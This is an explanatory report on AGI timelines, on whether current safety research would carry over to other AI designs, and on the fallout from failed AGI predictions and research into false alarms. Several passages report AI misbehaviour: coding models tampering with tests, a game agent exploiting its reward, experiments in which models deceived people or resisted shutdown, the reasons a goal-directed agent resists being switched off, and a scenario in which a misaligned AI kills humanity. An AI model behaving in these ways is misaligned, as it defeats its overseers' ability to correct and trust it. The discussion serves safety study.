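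Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to gain an extra year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

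Even if Amodei got everything he asked for, the delay would not be a long wait by itself. Two extra years would move Kokotajlo's median from 2030 to 2032 and Ord's from 2038 to 2040. A slowdown could make transformative AI arrive late only if governments kept renewing it or adopted something stronger. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence, because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas under a moratorium someone has to make the case for lifting the ban. He thinks a ban might get easier to keep as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end. Governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment, so that computing power did not build up in the meantime. But no such agreement existed at the end of 2026, and the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

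### What would change the odds

Identifying the cause of a stall requires tracking training compute as well as test scores. If Epoch's index rose by five points a year instead of 14 while training compute kept growing fivefold a year, scaling would probably have become less effective. If compute growth had slowed too, the cause might only be that companies had run short of money or chosen to scale more slowly.

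| Route to late arrival | Would raise the odds | Would lower the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling stops paying off | Two years of much smaller gains while compute grows as fast as before | Larger models keep gaining on new, harder tests |
| Investment bust | Cancelled chip orders; lenders refuse to refinance data centres | AI revenue catches up with spending; orders hold steady when shares fall |
| Deliberate slowdown | A US–Chinese agreement that inspectors can check; limits on chipmaking equipment | Paused training resumes within weeks; rivals use a pause to catch up |
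| Last abilities take decades | People keep having to rescue AI from long, vague tasks while its test scores rise | AI runs a business or research project for months without rescue |

Evidence on investment will arrive soonest, because companies report their spending every quarter. Evidence on the last missing abilities will take longest, because a fair test of months-long work takes months to run. Saturated benchmarks make both technical routes harder to judge, so replacing them would be useful whichever forecast is right.

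A long wait also becomes more likely with each year that AI falls short of the top experts. On Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026, the chance that AI will not match them by January 2037 is 24 per cent. If it has not done so by January 2029, that chance rises to 33 per cent, because 24 of the remaining 72 percentage points fall after January 2037. If it still has not by January 2033, the chance is 65 per cent. Neither updated figure accounts for anything else people learn in the meantime.

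## Whether today's safety work would apply to a different kind of AI

The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more likely researchers are to build it with methods other than today's. Current safety work that relies on the details of one model design may not help then, but some would apply to almost any machine that pursues a goal.

### What the work assumes

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on how the model is designed. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and a second program can scan those steps for signs of cheating. This works partly because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so long reasoning has to pass through the text. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers instead would produce no intermediate text to scan, and it could still be a large neural network. Interpretability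 research, which tries to work out what the activity inside a network represents, depends a little less on current designs. Its mathematical tools might work on another kind of network, but researchers would have to work out again what each part does.

Work on reward misspecification assumes only that developers train a system by scoring it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Coding models have since passed tests by tampering with them. Steven Byrnes explains in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the problem keeps coming back because developers want AI to find solutions they would not have thought of, and there is no principled difference between a clever solution and a loophole.

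Corrigibility means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Any agent that plans towards a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked whether a designer could solve this problem by adjusting the goal. If the agent gets too large a reward for being off, it will try to make people switch it off. If the reward exactly balances what the agent loses, it has no preference either way, but it also has no reason to keep the off switch working. This reasoning would apply even to a kind of AI nobody has thought of yet, provided it had stable goals and planned for them, which is only partly true of today's chatbots.

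An accident-reporting scheme needs almost no assumptions about the technology, because investigators have to know what a system did, what its operators allowed it to do and whom it harmed. Bad drafting can tie the scheme to one kind of AI, for example by requiring reports only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. People trained in safety work can also move between technologies. Paul Christiano, for example, studied how AI could learn from human preferences using video games as test cases, later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

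The most general work isn't necessarily the best. An accident-reporting scheme would still be useful after almost any change in AI, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to stop the next model from deceiving its users. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might catch that deception this year, though it might be useless in ten years.

### Google DeepMind's bet on the current paradigm

Google DeepMind has deliberately chosen safety work specific to the current kind of AI because it assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. This is the first core assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).

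Shah and colleagues argue that past progress came from more compute, more data and better algorithms, that these trends can plausibly continue at their historical rates for about five years, and that they should keep producing better models. Any rival method would start far behind in money and expertise, and companies have less reason to fund one while the current paradigm keeps working. Shah and colleagues know of no rival that comes close. They concede that rising costs could make cheaper alternatives more attractive, and that science has seen many changes of paradigm.

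Shah and colleagues at DeepMind consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that engineers can add to existing systems at short notice. They therefore leave out foundational research that could take many years, although they accept that it might eventually make AI safer.

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as systems that use large amounts of compute and data for learning and search, so a successor to the transformer would probably count. Their examples of a real break are AI that hardly learns at all and computer emulations of human brains. Their assumption that the paradigm will continue could therefore prove correct even if many particular safety techniques stopped working. For example, they note that if a model could learn enough after training to form new concepts, its goals might drift, which could undo whatever safety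 its training had provided. They judge present models too weak at this kind of learning for it to be an urgent problem, and leave it for later.

If progress stops, DeepMind expects much of its research to matter less, but it also expects the dangers that research addresses to shrink. If a new paradigm takes over, it expects that many of its plans "will no longer be appropriate" and that it will have to rethink its approach. If transformative AI is decades away, both could happen in turn, with progress stopping for ten years and then resuming with a new method. A company that stopped worrying during the pause would waste the time it had to prepare.

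Focusing safety research on today's designs makes sense for a company that may build the next powerful model, but it makes less sense for the field as a whole. The other leading developers have the same reasons to study the systems they sell, so work on other designs will depend mostly on universities, governments and donors.

### What carried over from earlier AI

The best example of safety work that carried over to a different kind of AI is learning from human preferences. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the reward for training the program. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots. With about an hour of human time, the researchers could teach a new behaviour, such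 as a backflip, without writing a reward for it.

Five years later, OpenAI used the same method on language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. These people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in much the same way.

This shows that a method can move between very different uses in a few years. But the Atari programs and the language models were both neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, so the method stayed within the paradigm as DeepMind defines it. Its safety benefits are also disputed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that rewarding a model for pleasing its judges encourages answers that influence people instead of informing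 them.

Older safety theory has a mixed record. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. That idea now shapes what researchers test for, and Bengio and colleagues cite several experiments since 2024 in which models behaved deceptively or resisted shutdown. The theory did not provide a way to prevent this behaviour. Another early idea was to have two AI systems debate while a person judged. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues first tried this in 2018 on images of handwritten digits, and the idea contributed to the methods DeepMind now groups under "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people check the work of other AI.

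Other theories have no known use in training or testing a leading model. Functional decision theory concerns how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices or run copies of it. Logical induction, from 2016, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, but the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. Corrigibility is an intermediate case. Developers use the word and want the property, but they mostly try to produce it with examples and feedback, because nobody has found a goal of the kind Soares and colleagues were looking for.

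Foundational theory has given engineers very little they can use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers wrote much of it, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. But lack of time is a much weaker objection if transformative AI is twenty years away. Theory is also cheap, since it requires few chips and its main expense is salaries. The record supports keeping a small number of theorists working through a long wait, without counting on them to solve the problem.

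### Yann LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks and used to lead Meta's fundamental AI research, thinks language models are a dead end for human-level AI. He wants machines to learn how the world works from video and other sensor data. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignores unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. An agent would use this "world model" to predict the likely results of possible actions, then choose those that meet its objective.

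In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024) called for AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His company, AMI Labs, describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". A guardrail here is a condition that every plan must satisfy, so the agent would reject a harmful plan before acting on it.

This is an advantage over training a model to refuse harmful requests and hoping that it always does. But someone still has to write the conditions in a form a machine can check. A robot told never to injure anyone would be only as safe as its predictions of what causes injury, and a powerful planner would tend to find plans that its world model wrongly rated as harmless. The theory of goal-directed agents and work on misspecified rewards would both apply almost unchanged.

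Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round in March 2026, according to AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Yann LeCun AMI Labs*. Its co-founder Mike Rabbat said it was still researching and building, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, and it had given no product plan or date. LeCun rejects the idea that AI could threaten human survival, and repeated this in a lecture in Paris that September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The most prominent alternative to language models is therefore being developed under someone who doesn't share the safety field's main worry.

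### Steven Byrnes on brain-like AI

Byrnes prepares for the possibility that somebody will build AGI by working out how the human brain learns or by reinventing something similar. He expects such an AI to learn through model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system builds a model of the world, plans with it and gets rewards for some outcomes. He thinks its safety problems would resemble those of the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s more than those of language models.

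Like MacAskill and Taylor, Byrnes thinks learning from human writing makes today's models easier to align, and he expects a brain-like AI to lack that advantage. Interpretability would also help less, because the AI would keep learning as it ran. Its developers would have to pause it repeatedly to study the changes, and a less careful competitor could overtake them. But the AI would still tend to exploit loopholes in its reward, and Byrnes thinks this problem would be worse than in today's models.

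Byrnes's own work is about what the reward should be. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) describes two plans, and admits that both have "severe issues" and that he has no better ones. One is to give the AI, early on, desires that people approve of, and hope they last as it learns. Byrnes worries that they would not last once it discovers new ideas and options. The other is to copy whatever makes people feel compassion and follow social rules. But human kindness may depend on living among others of roughly equal power and thinking at human speed, and an AI might not do either.

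He planned to spend 2026 trying to outline a workable reward function or prove that none exists. The Astera Institute has funded him since 2022. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could well fall outside that range. He also expects language models to stop improving before they reach AGI, though they were still improving in the autumn of 2026.

His work could matter even if they never do. Developers now train language models with much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022, so imitation may account for less of what the models do. *My research agenda and work* addresses a case between the two extremes for a similar reason. It tries to predict how developers will add continuous learning and better self-direction to language models, and to prepare alignment methods for the result. That kind of work would help if AI changed gradually, so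 it would be useful over a wider range of dates than work on either extreme.

### Scientist AI

The long-term part of Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI plan is to build a new kind of system that predicts without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues have set out a formal argument that its core, the Predictor, would be safe.

Before training, a separate process would label most text as something a person said. "The bridge is safe" would become "an engineer claimed on this date that the bridge is safe". The Predictor would then have to explain why someone made the claim instead of learning to repeat it. Its training score would depend only on how well it explained a fixed set of data, not on what happened after people used its answers, so, the argument goes, training would not teach it to manipulate them. Once in use, the Predictor would also estimate the harm an answer might cause. The system would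 withhold the answer if releasing it raised the odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer.

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way, and nothing in the training would push it to do so. As an illustration, if a disaster required 20 such errors and each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion. But errors often share a cause, and if the training data consistently understated one hazard, the Predictor could make all 20 at once. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to cover this. They measure safety against what the data supports, and their guarantee excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

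They also list requirements for the labelling process but give no algorithm that meets them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that experiments are still needed to test the assumptions, and that the argument does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, announced in September that Canada and Germany had promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Nvidia has also donated computing resources.

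The argument would apply to any predictor trained without feedback from its effects, whatever kind of network it used. It would not show that LeCun's planner or Byrnes's brain-like AI was itself safe, since both would choose actions to bring about particular results, but a reliable predictor could still check their plans. The table shows roughly how some current work would apply to each design.

| Current work | World-model planner | Brain-like AI | Scientist AI |
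|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Little use, because it plans in abstract summaries | Little use if it does not think in words | Some use, because it can list the statements behind an estimate |
| Learning from human preferences | Could help define the objective | Could supply a reward, but one full of loopholes | Ruled out, because it rewards approval |
| Theory of goal-directed agents | Applies directly | Applies directly | Explains what the design must avoid |
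| Limits on access to tools | Useful | Useful while people can still enforce them | Needed for the code that acts on predictions |

### How much time a new paradigm would take

AGI might not arrive much later even if it needs a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates the delay with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine more years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

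In the usual version of the rule, if something last happened *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for it to happen again is *a*/(*a* + *t*). That gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and of one as large as deep learning within about five. Alexander concludes that the need for a new paradigm is no excuse to ignore the risk.

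But the same formula gives a 47 per cent chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than ten years, and a 62 per cent chance for one as large as deep learning. Alexander thinks the formula overestimates these waits, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. Still, about even odds of a ten-year wait are not a good reason to avoid planning for one.

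Alexander also expects companies to switch quickly, because scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and the data centres now exist. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already knew, and progress would then continue. Astral Codex Ten's readers disagreed about how easy switching would be, and some argued that an AI that keeps learning on the job needs a different architecture from the start.

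DeepMind's reasons for its bet are also reasons to doubt that companies would switch methods within months. If no alternative is close to competitive, companies will have few finished ideas to try, and chips and staff chosen for one method will be less productive with another. The switch would probably be quick for a new kind of neural network that ran well on existing chips, but it could be slow for a method less like today's. Neural networks themselves spent decades out of favour before they succeeded.

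A fast switch to a different kind of AI would be the hardest case for safety researchers. They would have perhaps a few months to learn which of their methods still worked on an unfamiliar system that already had enormous computing power behind it. Some preparation for other designs is therefore worthwhile even for people who expect AGI soon, and much of it could take few resources. For example, a team that has built a monitor for language models could test it now on a small robot that plans with a world model, to find out whether the method depends on the AI thinking in words.

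## Whether failed AGI predictions have discredited AI safety

A long wait would test the AI safety field's reputation as well as its research, because several prominent people have said AGI was likely, or at least plausible, by about 2027. White House officials declared these predictions wrong in August 2025, although 2027 had still not begun as of early December 2026.

### What people predicted

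The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI agents automate programming early in 2027 and improve themselves into superintelligence within about a year. Meanwhile, China steals the leading US company's model, and the race between the two countries tightens. In one ending, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people keep control, though perhaps only a few of them.

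Neither of the team's two main forecasters thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team saw 2027 as close to the mode, the single most likely year.

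The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in each of the next two years, and spreads the other 50 per cent over the several decades after that. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is the end of 2029, but she still sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

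Other predictions came with no probability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In August 2025 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over" (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*).

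The heads of AI companies were at least as bold. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term unhelpful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). Amodei said in November 2024 that extending the current trends would lead to "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by 2026 or 2027, though he added that it could take longer. A few months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

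| Who and when | Role | Prediction | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Safety advocate | AGI by 2028 | 50% |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Safety advocate | AGI by 2031 | 50% |
| Tegmark, August 2025 | Safety advocate | AI that people could lose control over within two years | None |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Former OpenAI safety researcher, later an investor | AGI by 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" |
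| Anthropic, March 2025 | Company | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | Company head | AI smarter than the smartest person within two years | "Probably" |

Musk's deadline is the only one in the table that has passed, and few people would say he was right. He is also a company head, and a chief executive who is raising money gains from predicting an early date in a way that a non-profit forecaster does not. Some company heads also warn about AI, as Amodei has for years, and the public may not remember whether a prediction came from an executive or a forecaster.

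### How a scenario became a firm date

*AI 2027* reached far more people than its authors expected. Within weeks of its publication, the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview. Many readers took it as a firm prediction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says it asserts that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill every human at below 50 per cent.

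When the authors updated their forecast at the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that the end of the world had been postponed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared 2027, the old date for fully autonomous coding, with the early 2030s, though it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The authors objected that such comparisons exaggerate the change by setting an old mode against a new median or model output. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The authors wrote to each publication they thought had made errors. Only one replied, and it denied any error, according to the comments on the same post.

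The authors caused some of the confusion themselves. They had not prominently reported their old medians or their new mode, and their new website opened with Lifland's results, which journalists took for Kokotajlo's. Lifland admits that the title led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected. The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had qualified the date with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It also likened the story to an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning one faster than about four in five of the possibilities, but far fewer people saw that percentile than saw the title.

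### Whether the date keeps receding

AI researchers have wrongly predicted the arrival of human-level AI since at least the 1960s. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. The predictions that had already failed were also similar to those that could still come true.

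That is a good reason to give little weight to any single date, including a late one. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts haven't receded the way the older predictions did. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would pass a "point of no return" by 2030. In January 2026, his median for AGI was the end of 2030. The two milestones differ a little, but if his date had receded like the older ones, it would now be about 2035. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and is now 25 years earlier, even after the recent delays.

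*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical post on the EA Forum, points out that some well-known people with aggressive timelines have been wrong before. Musk was wrong in 2020, when he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Kokotajlo's earlier record is better. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI in a post that Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, judged largely right, although AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than Kokotajlo predicted and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. Confident sceptics have also done badly. A writer for The Argument who reviewed AI predictions for 2025 was struck by how poor they were when they were based mainly on whether the forecaster liked the technology.

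### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman said it felt like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. It had technical bugs, and OpenAI cut off access to all its older models without warning, then quickly reversed that decision. GPT-5 set records on benchmarks, but many users thought it was worse than the models it replaced.

Two days later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he disputed the idea of a rapid take-off, in which one company's model improves itself and leaves the rest behind. Sacks observed that the leading models scored about the same, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised. He did not deny that AI was improving, and he acknowledged that the race "could change", according to Axios'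 *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had a point about competition, because close rivals are some evidence that no company has begun to pull far ahead. But *AI 2027* had predicted the take-off for 2027, so nothing that happened in August 2025 could rule it out. Krishnan's claim was weaker still. One reply, quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, was that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model instead of a stronger one it already had.

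Opinion in Washington changed anyway, apparently just because GPT-5 was poorly named. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* complained that people there were quickly concluding that AI would not get much better. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent, even though progress was still fast.

### What safety advocates made of it

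That December, MIT Technology Review published interviews with prominent people who worry about AI. The interviewer spoke to 20 such people and reports in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that they remained committed to the cause, although most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the year.

Helen Toner told the magazine that she feared a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". If AGI did not arrive in 2027, critics would say that nobody should listen to these people again, which would also hurt advocates who had never given an early date. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, feared that if life still looked normal in 2027, people would feel that a whole worldview had been falsified. He was tired of being told that he must believe in short timelines because he worked on safety.

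Toner thought it would be unfair to dismiss someone who had given AGI only a 20 per cent chance, and a simple calculation supports her. Say one forecaster gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10 per cent. If it doesn't arrive, the second forecaster will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability the first did (90 per cent against 50), which is a modest reason to trust the second more. If the first had said 90 per cent, the ratio would be nine to one. A missed date should therefore damage the credibility of people who sounded certain much more, and the public can only guess how certain people were if they gave no probability.

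Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to the critics that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, he said, nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. He is right about the basic argument, but it is less help to someone asking a legislature to act this year, which is partly why Leicht fears that a crash would discredit safety rules.

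Kokotajlo defended making forecasts specific enough to test, and there is some evidence that this works. After *AI 2027* appeared, the blogger titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found faults in its timelines model. The forecasters corrected the model, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. Critics could not have corrected a vague warning this way. AI Futures Project's *About Us* also describes the rewards offered to critics, which were $100 for any error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. But Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario, and most of the public will judge it by whether the world changes in 2027.

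### The charge that the warnings helped the companies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, thinks the predictions have already done harm. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its developers free publicity by insisting that AGI was near. This made the companies rich, he says, and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He suspects it is one reason Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was so aggressive when Amodei resisted some military uses of Anthropic's models. Marcus also fears that people will ignore the warning when real AGI arrives.

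It's hard to say how much of this is true. Companies also attracted investment because hundreds of millions of people used their products, and Hegseth could have wanted the technology without having read any forecasts. The older version of the charge is easier to support. Salon (2024) asked why people who feared a catastrophe had funded, and in some cases founded, the companies racing to build AGI. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting them.

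Defenders of the field answer the separate accusation of crying wolf by asking for examples. Few of its well-known members have predicted a catastrophe by a date that has since passed. Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause nor that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk gave a date for disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people could be 5 to 20 years away, so his estimate can't be proved wrong before 2043. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about misuse such as fake news, not about a global catastrophe.

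This defence is mostly sound, but it defines a false alarm narrowly. Some advocates have proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, and a politician may well remember that as a failed prediction. In 2023, for example, the Future Society, a policy non-profit, set the lower limit for one category of potentially very dangerous models at 10²³ operations of training compute. Meta had already released a model above that limit for anyone to download.

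Marcus is no ally of Sacks. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years is not long. *AI 2027* thanks him, among others, for feedback, though he later called it a work of fiction.

### How much damage the episode did

Disappointment with GPT-5 does not seem to have deterred state lawmakers from regulating AI safety. In September 2025, seven weeks after GPT-5 came out, California's governor signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, when AGI talk was at its height. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. But both bills were well under way before the release, so they don't show whether lawmakers would have started them afterwards.

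The federal government moved the other way. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But he had revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety that January, seven months before GPT-5 launched, so the launch probably gave his officials a new argument for a policy they already had. The European Union has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The main reasons were unfinished technical standards and the cost to business.

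By the autumn of 2026, AI safety had regained much of whatever credibility it had lost. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). Six days later Trump, whose adviser had declared imminent AGI disproven, signed a voluntary accord with technology companies (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, suggests that the government did not consider the whole subject a distraction.

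Advocates won this attention back because new models kept beating old tests and AI agents broke into real companies, not because they explained their medians better. If progress stopped, existing systems could still cause accidents, but nobody could answer a sceptic by pointing to the latest model. Missed dates would also accumulate, with Anthropic's passing in early 2027, Tegmark's that August, Kokotajlo's latest median at the end of 2030 and Lifland's in 2035. The GPT-5 episode ended within months because the sceptics were wrong about progress, but in a real stall they would be right, and their case would look stronger each year.

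Some defenders of the field already accept that critics will be right to accuse it of crying wolf if no AI capable of taking over has appeared by the mid-2030s. Researchers who want to be taken seriously then could now publish the full range of dates they consider plausible, including the chance of a long wait, so that they can later show what they predicted. Leicht thinks it is too late for the best-known advocates to build such a record, but most people in the field have never made a public forecast.

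## What research on false alarms shows about lost trust

Advocates who worry about failed AGI predictions usually bring up the boy who cried wolf. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones proved false. They have found the effect in laboratories and sometimes among people in tornado-prone areas, but less consistently than the fable suggests.

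### In the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) described experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock, learned that it was cancelled, and then received a second warning. They were less afraid the second time. In one version, the three-minute warning had three stages, and volunteers could protect themselves at any point. Most who did so acted as soon as the first stage began, so Breznitz then varied how long people had to decide.

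*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a later experiment that was closer to an everyday decision. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. A computer advised most participants when to salt, and LeClerc varied the chance of a freeze at which it advised salting. He analysed the choices of 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing.

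| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that people chose as they would have without the advice. Trust rose a little as false alarms fell, but compliance didn't keep rising with it. The most trusted adviser missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and people ignored its advice. The best policy was to advise salting at a 20 per cent chance of freezing, although nearly two thirds of those warnings were false.

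Some participants also saw the probability of a freeze. Among those advised at the 20 per cent threshold, seeing it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost per night from about $1,050 to $991. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent had no statistically significant effect on compliance or cost. LeClerc concluded that adding a probability works better than issuing fewer warnings. But more than half of every adviser's recommendations to salt were wrong, so the results don't show how people would treat a reliable adviser.

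But in an earlier experiment in the same thesis, participants followed similar advice for only three nights on average before going against it. When the first batch of forecasts was inaccurate, their trust didn't recover after the forecasts improved.

### In tornado country

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, though the proportion varies by place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. However, casualty figures don't show whether people had ignored the warnings.

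Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 residents within a few weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet residents had little idea of the ratio. Almost two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of these areas had ratios above 50 per cent.

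Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings, based on four surveys with 4,049 usable responses from the south-eastern United States. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who go to the trouble of sheltering remember the times when nothing happened. After a false alarm, respondents reported much more relief than anger.

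These studies reached different results partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties across the country, Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, and Lim and colleagues asked about any past tornado in one region. In the south-eastern surveys, false-alarm ratios also varied little among respondents. The average was about 87 per cent, and the ratio was 100 per cent for nearly a third of respondents. Counties had received only about a dozen warnings in five years, so one more confirmed tornado could change a county's ratio by eight percentage points.

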